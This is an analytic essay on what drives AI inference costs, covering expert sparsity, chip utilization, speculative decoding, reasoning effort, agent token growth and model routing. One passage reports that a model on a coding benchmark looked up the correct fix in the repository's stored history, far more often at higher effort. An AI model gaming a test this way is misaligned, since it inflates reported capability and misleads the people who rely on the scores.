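DeepSeek-V4 combines sparse attention with compression, which merges the saved keys and values of several tokens into one entry. DeepSeek estimates that at a length of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOP per token and V4-Flash needs 10%. Hardware improving at Epoch AI's rate would take more than three years to match V4-Pro's reduction. On short texts, where attention takes little computation, V4-Pro needs about a third more FLOP per token than V3.2 because it has 49 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion.

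Sparse attention saves the most computation on the longest inputs, which are the most expensive to process, while early exit and zero-computation experts save computation on easy tokens.

### When an average is enough

As the cost equation showed, a forecaster can still use a single average as long as the mix of inputs and the rule for deciding how much of the model runs both stay the same.

The mix matters much more for some designs than for others. In LongCat-Flash, the arithmetic would rise only 16% above the average even if every token used the maximum number of experts. Text length can have a larger effect. Suppose that, for the dense model in the table, 90% of tokens follow 1,000 earlier tokens and 10% follow 100,000. The average is then 35 billion FLOP per token. If the share following 100,000 rises to 30%, as it might when customers start using AI agents that work on long documents,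 the average rises 46% to 51 billion. This cancels almost a year of hardware progress at Epoch AI's rate.

The rule usually changes when a developer releases a new model. If Meituan lowered the target in LongCat-Flash from eight ordinary experts to six, the average would fall once, by about 8%. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with V4-Pro raises the arithmetic per token on short texts and cuts it by almost three-quarters on very long ones. On the same chips, costs would rise for a company with short queries and fall for one with million-token queries, so a forecaster needs a new average for each company.

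## Why saved arithmetic is not the same as saved money

The third premise of the argument from chip prices, that utilization stays stable, fails for mixtures of experts. In one benchmark, DeepSeek R1 ran at about ten times the utilization on Nvidia's GB200 chips as on the older H100, so its cost per token fell far more than the price of peak computing did. Lower utilization can also cancel out a saving in arithmetic. With 128 users, a model that does 94% less arithmetic than another can take almost as long to write each token.

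### The slower of two limits

The earlier formula for batching follows the roofline model, which takes the larger of the time to read parameters from memory and the time to do the arithmetic. When an H100 generates text for a single user, the reading takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. Halving the arithmetic would therefore save no time, while halving the number of bytes read would halve the time.

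*Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) uses a slightly different formula for mixtures of experts, which adds memory time and arithmetic time. Memory time grows with the number of experts the chip loads, and arithmetic time grows with the number of tokens. In both formulas, the cost of a small batch depends mostly on the number of experts loaded.

### How many experts a batch loads

Batching lets a dense model use each parameter it reads for every user in the batch. This works less well for a mixture of experts, because different tokens need different experts. In each of its expert layers, DeepSeek R1 picks 8 of 256 experts per token. If it picks independently for each token and uses all experts equally often, a given token skips a given expert with probability 1 − 8/256. All B tokens in a batch skip it with that probability raised to the power of B, so the expected share of experts that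 the chips must load is

1 − (1 − 8/256)^B.

Erdil uses the same formula to estimate how many parameters a mixture of experts reads. The table applies it to R1, which has about 17 billion parameters that always run and 654 billion in the routed experts. The last column compares R1 with a dense model of the same total size, using the roofline model for H100s and 8-bit numbers. This comparison ignores the KV cache and communication between chips.

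| Tokens per step | Share of experts loaded | Parameters read (billions) | Parameters read per token (billions) | Time per step (dense model = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 | 37 | 6% |
| 8 | 22% | 164 | 20 | 24% |
| 32 | 64% | 434 | 14 | 65% |
| 128 | 98% | 660 | 5.2 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 671 | 0.67 | 30% |
| 5,400 | 100% | 671 | 0.12 | 6% |

R1 does about 6% of the dense model's arithmetic in every row. With one user, it also takes about 6% of the time, because it reads only the experts it uses. With 128 users, it reads nearly all of its parameters and takes only 2% less time than the dense model. The full saving returns at about 5,400 tokens per step, when R1's arithmetic takes as long as reading all its parameters. The dense model reaches that point at about 300 tokens per step.

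A single 8,000-token prompt exceeds the 5,400-token threshold, so sparsity saves money when the model reads prompts, even with few users. When the model writes, each user contributes only one token per step, so the provider needs thousands of simultaneous users to get the full benefit.

Measurements roughly agree with the formula. *XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) calculated that R1 would load about 57 experts for 8 tokens and 163 for 32, and measured similar numbers. Patel and colleagues measured 50–60% of experts per layer at a batch size of about 32, a little below the predicted 64%.

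Loading fewer experts raises output speed less than one might expect. Vankov and colleagues limited each batch to a set of experts that suited its tokens as a group. This cut the number of experts loaded by up to 30%, but raised output speed by at most 13% and lowered accuracy by up to 1%.

### Spreading the experts over many chips

R1's parameters fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and every user also needs a KV cache. Providers therefore spread the experts over many chips, which is called expert parallelism. According to Patel and colleagues, if a provider with 64 chips runs eight separate copies of the model on eight chips each, every chip stores 32 experts per layer. If all 64 chips share one copy, each chip stores only four. That frees memory for more users, and each expert can process tokens from eight times as many users every time a chip reads it.

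Sharing one copy creates a lot of traffic between chips. In each expert layer, every token's data must travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results must travel back. Nvidia's NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second per Blackwell chip in each direction, while the networks between servers usually carry 50 to 100. H100 and B200 servers link only eight chips with NVLink. The rack-sized GB200 NVL72 links 72, so a provider can spread experts over dozens of chips without using the slower network, as SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* explains.

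Uneven routing leaves some chips idle, because a layer can't finish until the busiest chip does. Patel and colleagues estimate that with four users on eight chips, each chip has a little over a 10% chance of receiving no tokens in a given layer. In a test by Vankov and colleagues, the busiest chip had to load 25.6 experts. Choosing experts with each chip's load in mind reduced this to 8.6 without hurting accuracy.

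For small batches, providers can instead split every expert across all the chips, which gives each chip an equal share of the work. Splitting experts requires more communication per layer, so it becomes the more expensive choice as batches grow.

### DeepSeek R1 on two generations of chips

InferenceX is an open-source benchmark that runs models on real chips and publishes each run's settings and logs, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. The results below are for 8-bit numbers and requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. They use SemiAnalysis' July 2026 estimates of what large cloud companies pay per hour to own and run a chip: $1.17 for an H100, $1.73 for a B200 and $1.86 for a GB200.

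The figures for the GB200 rack come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100* compares more similar hardware, because both chips come in servers of eight. SemiAnalysis also tested Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model, on the same workload. Utilization follows from the costs and the 2-FLOP rule.

| Model and newer chip | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens, H100 | Cost per million tokens, newer chip | Cost ratio | Utilization, H100 → newer chip |
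|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, GB200 | 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7.2 | 2.1% → 9.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, GB200 | 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 | 0.8% → 8.4% |
| DeepSeek R1, GB200 | 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 | 0.6% → 7.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, B200 | 45 | $0.44 | $0.092 | 4.8 | 2.8% → 8.6% |
| DeepSeek R1, B200 | 71 | $1.16 | $0.17 | 6.8 | 1.1% → 4.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, B200 | 97 | $2.11 | $0.34 | 6.2 | 0.6% → 2.3% |
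| Llama 3.3 70B, B200 | 38 | $0.18 | $0.074 | 2.4 | 13% → 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, B200 | 58 | $0.28 | $0.095 | 2.9 | 8% → 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, B200 | 78 | $0.37 | $0.124 | 3.0 | 6% → 12% |

According to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's peak rate with 8-bit numbers but costs 1.6 times as much per hour. Peak computing per dollar therefore improved only 1.6-fold, and for the B200 it improved 1.5-fold. Higher utilization accounts for the rest of the drop in cost. At 77 tokens per second, for example, a 1.6-fold gain in peak computing per dollar and a tenfold gain in utilization cut R1's cost 16-fold. A forecaster who assumed stable utilization would have expected the cost to fall by 37%, but it fell by 94%.

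The gain also depends on request length. With 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, Llama was 3.0, 4.2 and 8.0 times cheaper on the B200 than on the H100 at three increasing speeds, according to SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — B200 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*. R1 was about 12, 9 and 14 times cheaper in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*. The R1 ratios are less reliable. As the speed increases, the number of simultaneous requests on the B200 falls from 1,577 to 59 and then rises to 139, so the three points probably come from very different setups.

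None of these tests completely isolates the chip's effect. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) point out in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that software written for the H100's generation doesn't run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite it. SemiAnalysis also warns that costs aren't fully comparable between ordinary setups and those that use separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, because for the separate setups it divides by only the chips doing one of the two jobs. These problems make the exact ratios uncertain but are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 1.6 and 16.

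### Why R1 gained more than Llama

Memory size is probably an important reason. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, slightly less than R1's parameters need in the 8-bit format. The model therefore has to be split across more than one H100 server, and chips in different servers have to communicate over the slower network. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room for users' caches. Llama needs only about 70 gigabytes and fits on a single H100.

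The H200 is a useful check because it has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100 but more memory, at 141 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares it with the B300, a later Blackwell chip. Running R1 was 2.0 times cheaper on the B300 at the lowest of three speeds and 1.5 times cheaper at the middle one, but 17% more expensive at the highest. The H200 costs only 4% more per hour than the H100, yet Blackwell's improvement would look modest when measured from the H200 and dramatic when measured from the H100.

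The high ratios at high speeds also reflect how close the H100 is to its limit. Going from 54 to 100 tokens per second raises R1's cost by a third on the GB200 and almost fourfold on the H100. At 100 tokens per second, the H100 setup handles only about 16 requests at a time, compared with 333 for the GB200. Above the older chips' top speed, the ratio is undefined because they can't run that fast at any price.

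Comparing chips in different number formats can make the gain look even larger. Patel and colleagues compared the H100, which has no 4-bit mode, in 8-bit format with Blackwell systems in 4-bit format. They found that the Blackwell systems delivered 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar at 40 tokens per second and 65 times as many at 116 tokens per second.

The savings from using smaller numbers also depend on how fast the model generates tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B200* reports about the same cost for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers on the B200 at about 50 tokens per second. The 4-bit format is about a quarter cheaper at 75 tokens per second and almost half as expensive at 100. Patel and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy with 4-bit numbers, but their test was too easy to rule out larger losses on hard problems.

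The result also depends on the prices buyers pay. At 71 tokens per second, a B200 processes about ten times as many R1 tokens as an H100, which makes it 6.8 times cheaper per token at the owners' costs above. SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H100* reports that the B200 costs only 1.34 times as much per hour for smaller cloud companies, which raises its cost advantage per token to about 7.6 times. At the rents Ornn reported for September 2026, the advantage would be about 4.9 times.

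### Where the rack stops helping

B200 and GB200 chips belong to the same generation, so comparing them shows roughly how much linking more chips together contributes. In SemiAnalysis's figures for R1, the GB200 rack was 2.2 times cheaper than the B200 at 76 tokens per second per user and 3.3 times cheaper at 120, but the costs were equal at 164. The rack's 16-fold cost advantage over the H100 at 77 tokens per second is therefore roughly a sevenfold gain from the B200 multiplied by a 2.2-fold gain from the rack.

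Fast service requires small batches, and a small batch can run on eight chips. The links to the other chips then bring little benefit, although the buyer still pays for them. In the results Patel and colleagues published in February 2026, the rack lost its advantage at about 130 tokens per second. The later figure of 164 suggests that this threshold depends partly on software and test settings.

The pattern is even clearer for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, a million tokens at the lowest of three speeds cost $0.008 on the GB300 rack, about a seventh of the B200's $0.059. At the two higher speeds, the rack was 20% and 12% more expensive. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* reports that on another workload, at 200 tokens per second per user, the GB200 rack cost almost three times as much as the B200. A buyer who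 needs fast answers might therefore pay more by choosing the same rack that makes slow, large-scale work much cheaper.

### Better software on the same chips

Costs can also fall without new hardware. Patel and colleagues report that between December 2025 and January 2026, new software made AMD's chips run R1 up to twice as fast. New software also doubled the B200's output at some speeds in about four months. With one mature software package, the H200's output did not change over a similar period because it was already close to the chip's theoretical limit. Software gains are therefore likely to be largest soon after a chip comes out.

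Ibarra and colleagues compare costs over a longer period. They estimate that running R1 at 200 tokens per second per user on Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, costs a fifth as much as on the GB200 with 2025 software and a third as much as on the GB200 in July 2026. This implies that the GB200's cost fell by about 40%. The cloud company CoreWeave measured the 2025 figures and SemiAnalysis the later ones, so differences between their tests may account for part of the fall.

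One important software method, speculative decoding, saves money by doing more arithmetic. A small model, or an extra part of the main model, guesses several tokens ahead. The main model then checks them all in one pass and keeps the correct ones up to the first mistake. If each guess has probability α of being right and one pass checks γ tokens, Erdil estimates the average number of tokens gained as

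(1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α).

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, this is 2.95 tokens per pass. The main model does four tokens' worth of arithmetic to produce about three, but if it is dense, it reads its parameters only once per pass. When memory is the bottleneck, tokens per second nearly triple, before accounting for the time spent making the guesses.

Speculative decoding should help a mixture of experts less, because checking four tokens can require more experts. For a single user, the loading formula implies that R1 would read about 95 billion parameters instead of 37 billion, leaving a gain of only about 16%. In practice the penalty is smaller. Vankov and colleagues found that consecutive tokens often share two to three times as many experts as unrelated ones. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) reports that an estimate based only on the bytes read is too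 pessimistic even when it uses the actual number of experts.

In tests by Patel and colleagues, R1's built-in version of speculative decoding cut the cost per million tokens from $0.251 to $0.057 in one setup, with no significant loss of accuracy. Hardware improving at Epoch AI's rate would take almost four years to reduce the cost that much. On the GB300 at 150 tokens per second per user, the cost fell from $2.35 to $0.11, a factor of 21. Gains shrink with large batches, because the chip then has less unused arithmetic capacity for checking guesses.

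At very high speeds, even memory bandwidth doesn't explain the time a chip takes. For GLM-5, another mixture of experts, the combined bandwidth of eight B200s would in theory allow 3,047 tokens per second for one user in 4-bit format. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that the fastest result on any system before TileRT was 181, because chips lose time starting and synchronizing thousands of small programs. TileRT combines these into one continuous program and reached 340 on eight B200s, even though it used 8-bit numbers. It can serve only one request at a time, so its cost per token is high.

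### When the ratios come closer together

One hardware generation has many price-performance ratios, which can vary widely. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that R1 is about 1.5 times cheaper to run on Vera Rubin than on the GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and three times cheaper at 200 to 250. These estimates rely on CoreWeave's tests of a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis has not verified the tests. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises costs up to 35 times lower than on the GB300 for long agent tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is the manufacturer's maximum, and SemiAnalysis had not reviewed it when NVIDIA published it.

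The lowest of these ratios is close to the ratio expected from the specifications. Vera Rubin has 2.8 times the GB200's memory bandwidth and costs 1.9 times as much per hour to own and run, so it provides about 1.4 times as much bandwidth per dollar. The ratios for the B300 and H200 were also fairly close to their specifications. From the H200 to the B300, arithmetic per dollar rose 1.2-fold and bandwidth per dollar fell by a tenth, while the cost ratios for R1 ranged from 0.9 to 2.0.

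In both comparisons, the older system could fit the whole model on chips joined by its fast links. The ratios also stay closer together when both systems run well below their top speed, use the same number format and have mature software. Having enough simultaneous users helps too, because a large batch lets both systems read each expert once for many tokens.

Long texts can bring the ratios closer together for a different reason. Larger batches stop helping once the chip spends most of its time reading users' separate KV caches. Erdil calculates this for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 earlier tokens, generating each new token requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache per user. Once a batch has more than about seven users, reading the caches takes longer than reading the parameters. On H100s at $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million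 output tokens, whatever the batch size.

For such a model, costs should fall with memory bandwidth per dollar, which improved 1.6-fold between the H100 and the B200. DeepSeek's models have much smaller caches but do more arithmetic for each number they read from the cache. Erdil expects arithmetic to become their main limit on texts as short as 10,000 tokens, so their costs on long texts should follow peak computing per dollar more closely.

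Gains from higher utilization are also limited. R1 used 8.4% of the GB200's peak at 77 tokens per second, so even perfect utilization would make it only about 12 times cheaper to run on that chip.

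## Reasoning length, agents and routing between models

The largest differences in cost between tasks come from the number of tokens they take. In LongCat-Flash, one token takes at most 1.7 times as much arithmetic as another, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that an AI agent fixing a software bug uses about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code. Average costs can still follow chip prices, but they stop doing so when buyers respond to cheaper computing by letting models work longer, or when a provider changes how long its models think.

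### Reasoning models and effort settings

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to try different approaches and detect its own mistakes. Customers pay the output rate for the tokens in these steps, called thinking tokens, often without being able to see them. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), thinking tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost across runs with reasoning switched on.

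*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) measures the effect in one model with 4 billion parameters. The model answered 53.0% of questions correctly without thinking, using 1,943 tokens on average, and 77.1% with thinking, using 8,728. The parameters were the same in both runs, so the 24-point gain came entirely from using 4.5 times as many tokens.

Many models also have an effort setting, with levels such as low, high and max. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. GLM-5.3's score on a coding benchmark rose from 31.4% to 34.5% when its output grew from 50,000 to 75,000 tokens per task.

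A forecaster can't assume that "high" effort on a new model uses as much computation as "high" on the old one, because effort controls work differently across models. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI's gpt-oss learned to follow effort keywords in its instructions, Qwen3's thinking stops when it reaches a limit, and Kimi K3's training penalized work that exceeded a token budget.

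With adaptive reasoning, the model decides how long to think. Current models are not good at keeping their thinking brief on easy questions when set to high effort. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every effort level, the highest level still cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On software engineering tasks of this kind, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

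Another way to buy a better result is repeated sampling, which means running the model several times and keeping the best answer. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability R, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − R)^k.

If R is 20%, four attempts raise this chance to 59% and use four times the computation, while 16 attempts raise it to 97% and use 16 times the computation.

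Sun and colleagues tested a cheaper rule for customers who can check answers, which is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the first answer fails the check. The rule saved a median of 25% on competition maths, 42% on science questions and 16% on software engineering, compared with always using the highest effort. Every model succeeded at least as often, partly because the rule allows a second attempt. The average cost of the same tasks can therefore fall by a quarter or more just because a customer tries the lowest effort first.

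### Why longer agent runs cost so much more

An agent works in steps. It calls a model, uses a tool such as a test program, adds the result to its text and calls the model again. Each call includes all the earlier text. If every step adds t tokens, the input over n steps is

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2.

Doubling the number of steps almost quadruples the input. Sun and colleagues' measurements fit this well. When GPT-5.6 Sol's effort went from low to extra high on software engineering tasks, calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4 (1.9-fold) and the input charge rose from $0.17 to $0.60 (3.5-fold).

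Switching off reasoning can therefore make an agent more expensive. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, solved both without reasoning and at low reasoning effort, it averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. It cost 4.6 times as much without reasoning, because the extra input cost more than the thinking tokens would have.

Models differ in how many extra tokens they use on problems they fail to solve. Bai and colleagues compared 100 problems that none of their eight models solved with 230 that all of them solved. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the unsolved ones, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. Models probably use these extra tokens because they are poor at recognizing when to give up.

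### The spread of costs

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) measured the cost of running AI models on 30 problems from the 2026 AIME maths contest. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each problem five times at each of two settings, and the other models attempted each problem once.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Median cost per call | Mean | 95th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default | 93% | $0.018 | $0.023 | $0.051 | $0.089 |
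| Claude Sonnet 5, default | 91% | $0.041 | $0.070 | $0.244 | $0.533 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 93% | $0.042 | $0.080 | $0.317 | $0.587 |
| Claude Fable 5, default | 100% | $0.105 | $0.216 | $0.727 | $1.989 |

The mean cost is well above the median for every model because a few calls are very expensive. A single problem accounted for 31% of Claude Fable 5's bill, which makes its mean hard to measure. Moon's 95% interval for that mean runs from 11 to 37 cents, a factor of 3.3, as much as three years of hardware progress at Epoch AI's rate. A forecaster who compares two models on 30 problems could easily mistake this noise for a trend.

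The two Sonnet rows should describe the same service, because Anthropic's documentation lists high effort as the default, but their mean costs differ by 15%. Moon's interval for the difference excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though still a possible one.

Token use varies even more for coding agents. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. Averaged over models and runs, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. When a model repeated a problem, its highest token count was typically twice its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times its lowest. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the gap remained on problems that every model solved.

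*TokenCast* (2026) also found a wide spread when GPT-5.4 repeated 48 tasks from four benchmarks. Systems other than agents have this problem too. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked three models the same maths questions six times each. On average, the longest run used 2.6 times as many thinking tokens as the shortest, and in the most extreme case it used 9.7 times as many.

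People can't reliably judge a task's cost from how hard it looks. In tests by Bai and colleagues, 6.7% of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. Their predictions had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low.

Forecasters don't need to predict the cost of individual runs, because the cost equation uses only the average. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, coding agents received task descriptions that ranged from raw test output to the complete fix. The description did not change how much costs varied between runs, but the distribution of costs took little effort to predict. Estimating the average does require many tasks, however. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared cleaner and messier versions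 of the same code on 27 tasks, with ten runs of each. The change in input tokens ranged from −47% to +44% across tasks, with a median of −4.5%.

### Lower token prices and higher bills

Qwen-3.5-9B cost more per request than GPT-5-nano despite its lower token price, and the same happens with other models. Chen and colleagues ran eight models on nine benchmarks and compared every pair on each benchmark. In 21.8% of the 252 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more. In a revised version of the paper that added agent tasks, the share was 32%.

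Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more across the nine benchmarks. On one maths problem, both models reached the correct answer by a similar route, but GPT-5.2 used 461 thinking tokens and Gemini used 11,749, which made Gemini's answer about 2.5 times as expensive. When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of thinking tokens, the number of reversals fell by 70%.

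The largest reversal was a factor of 28, between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Haiku ran without extended thinking. The comparison also does not account for success rates, so a model with a higher bill may still have the lower cost-of-pass.

A small model can do more arithmetic per problem than a large one. *OckBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3.5-9B used an average of 116,200 tokens per problem and scored 21.5%. A larger model from the same family, with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, used 26,200 tokens and scored 67.5%. By the 2-FLOP rule, the small model did 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per problem, more than twice the large model's 0.9 × 10¹⁵.

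### How buyers respond to cheaper computing

Since more computation buys a better score, a buyer has to decide how much to use. Suppose the score rises with the logarithm of computation:

score = a + b ln F,

where F is the computation per query and a and b are constants. Every doubling of F then adds the same number of points, b × ln 2, or about 0.69b. If each point is worth v dollars to the buyer and a FLOP costs p dollars, the net benefit of a query is

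v × (a + b ln F) − p × F.

One more FLOP adds vb ÷ F dollars of value and costs p dollars. The added value shrinks as F grows, so the buyer should keep adding computation until the two are equal:

vb ÷ F = p, which gives F = vb ÷ p.

Spending per query is p × F = vb, which does not depend on p, the price of computing. If p halves, the buyer uses twice as much computation, gets a higher score and spends the same amount.

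DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score rose 9.2 points when tokens grew 2.5-fold, which gives a rough value of b = 9.2 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 10. For GLM-5.3 on its coding benchmark, b is about 8. One can base v on the price of an error, as *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) does. If a wrong answer costs the buyer $1, each percentage point of accuracy is worth one cent, and with b ≈ 10 the best amount to spend per query is about 10 cents.

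The table shows this buyer's choices as tokens get cheaper, using the token price as p. The last column assumes instead that the score stops rising after 10,000 tokens.

| Price per million tokens | Best number of tokens | Bill per query | Score compared with first row | Bill if scores plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5,000 | 10 cents | – | 10 cents |
| $10 | 10,000 | 10 cents | +7 points | 10 cents |
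| $5 | 20,000 | 10 cents | +14 points | 5 cents |
| $2.50 | 40,000 | 10 cents | +21 points | 2.5 cents |

A buyer who wants only the original score can keep using 5,000 tokens and pay 1.25 cents instead of 10. The cost of a fixed capability therefore falls in proportion to the price of computing, even though the bill of the buyer in the table doesn't change. A forecast based on chip prices can therefore be wrong about what customers spend even when it correctly predicts the cost of a capability.

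### What constant spending depends on

The bill stays constant as the price falls only if the curve is logarithmic. If the score rose with the square root of F, the gains from extra computation would shrink more slowly, and halving the price would double the best bill. If the score were a − c ÷ F, with c a constant, the gains would shrink faster, and halving the price would cut the best bill by 29%. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves, for an idealized system, that each further unit of quality takes at least as many tokens as the one before. All three curves have that property, so choosing between them requires measurements.

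A logarithmic curve can't continue forever on a test with a maximum score of 100%. Starting from 67.1%, with b at 10, DeepSeek's model would reach 100% with 27 times as many tokens. At Epoch AI's rate of hardware progress, the same budget would buy that many tokens in about eight years, but the real curve must flatten before then.

Once more computation stops raising the score, a buyer has no reason to use more, and the bill falls at the same rate as prices, as in the last column of the table. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) plots benchmark scores against tokens for models from successive half-years and finds diminishing returns and a plateau in every period. The number of tokens at the peak generally grew over time, so a buyer's spending could fall while one model is in use and rise again when a better one comes out. The curves combine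 many models, so they are weak evidence about where any single model levels off.

Bai and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and found that accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agent more often went back to view and edit the same files. But an agent that gets stuck also runs for longer, so this comparison doesn't show that a larger budget would be useless.

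Waiting time changes the result a great deal. Sun and colleagues value a user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. At 100 tokens per second, a million tokens take 2.8 hours, which adds $93 to their cost. If q is the waiting cost per unit of computation, the best amount is F = vb ÷ (p + q), and the computing bill is

p × F = vb × p ÷ (p + q).

If waiting costs the buyer $93 per million tokens, a fall in the token price from $10 to $5 leads the buyer to use only 5% more tokens, and the computing bill drops by 47%. Constant spending therefore describes agents that run unattended better than it describes a person waiting for a reply. In one test of GPT-5.6 Terra by Sun and colleagues, waiting accounted for over 80% of the total cost at every setting.

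*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* shows a similar effect on the choice of model. On difficult maths problems, reasoning models were worth their extra cost once an error cost more than $0.20. When waiting was priced at up to $5 a minute, they were generally worth it only if an error cost more than $10.

The derivation also assumes that buyers know the curve, but they rarely learn whether a cheaper setting would have worked. Benchmarks can lead them to overestimate b. In one software engineering test, the code's stored history sometimes contained the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77% to 59%. A company whose problems have no stored solution would gain less from extra effort than the original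 benchmark suggests.

### Larger tasks and more computation per task

The average number of tokens per task has risen sharply since reasoning models appeared. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates two possible causes. Models may use more computation relative to what a person would charge for the same task, or they may take on tasks that would also take a person longer. The rise in tokens therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is getting more expensive.

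Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and an AI does a one-hour task for $2. A newer model does a ten-hour task for $20. The bill is ten times as large, but the AI still costs 2% as much as the person, so the price of a given amount of work hasn't changed. In the cost equation, the input mix has shifted toward larger tasks. This kind of improvement can continue as long as models keep getting better.

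If the model instead fails the one-hour task at $2 and succeeds only at $40, its cost rises from 2% to 40% of the person's, so each dollar replaces less human labor. The buyer can accept such increases only a few times before the AI costs more than the person. Greenblatt thinks that in some areas where answers are easy to check, doubling the length of task a model can do might take eight times the computation. Each doubling also doubles the human cost, so the AI's relative cost would grow fourfold each time, from 2% to 8%, then 32%, then 128%.

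Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models handling larger tasks at a similar relative cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post's curves use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it. A commenter suggests testing it by checking whether inference costs double faster than the length of the tasks models can complete.

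### Routers and sudden changes in average cost

A router is software that decides which model should answer a query. OpenAI introduced one in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools needed and requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept retraining it on evidence such as which answers users preferred and when they switched models manually. Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions of both models, so the computation behind an answer could depend on how much someone had already used ChatGPT that day.

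The router greatly increased the use of reasoning. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of a report by WIRED, says that the share of free users using reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% in four months. Suppose that these are also the shares of queries, and that a reasoning answer costs 20 times as much as a fast one. With 1% of queries going to the reasoning model, the average query costs

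0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19 units.

With 7%, it costs 2.33 units, almost twice as much. Chip prices did not change, but the bill rose about as much as it would have if the price of computing had doubled.

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching to reasoning for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. If the share returned to 1%, the average cost in this example would have halved at once, while hardware improvements at Epoch AI's rate would take 1.7 years to do the same. Cost may not have been the only reason for the change. WIRED reported that the router had reduced daily use because people preferred faster answers.

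Several other methods then replaced the router. According to Willison's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, could decide when to think, although ChatGPT's Auto mode still chose between models. In March 2026, OpenAI moved automatic switching into a settings menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. Leviim's *ChatGPT Models Explained* reports that on September 14 OpenAI ended automatic switching to higher thinking levels for Plus and Pro subscribers, who now choose the level themselves.

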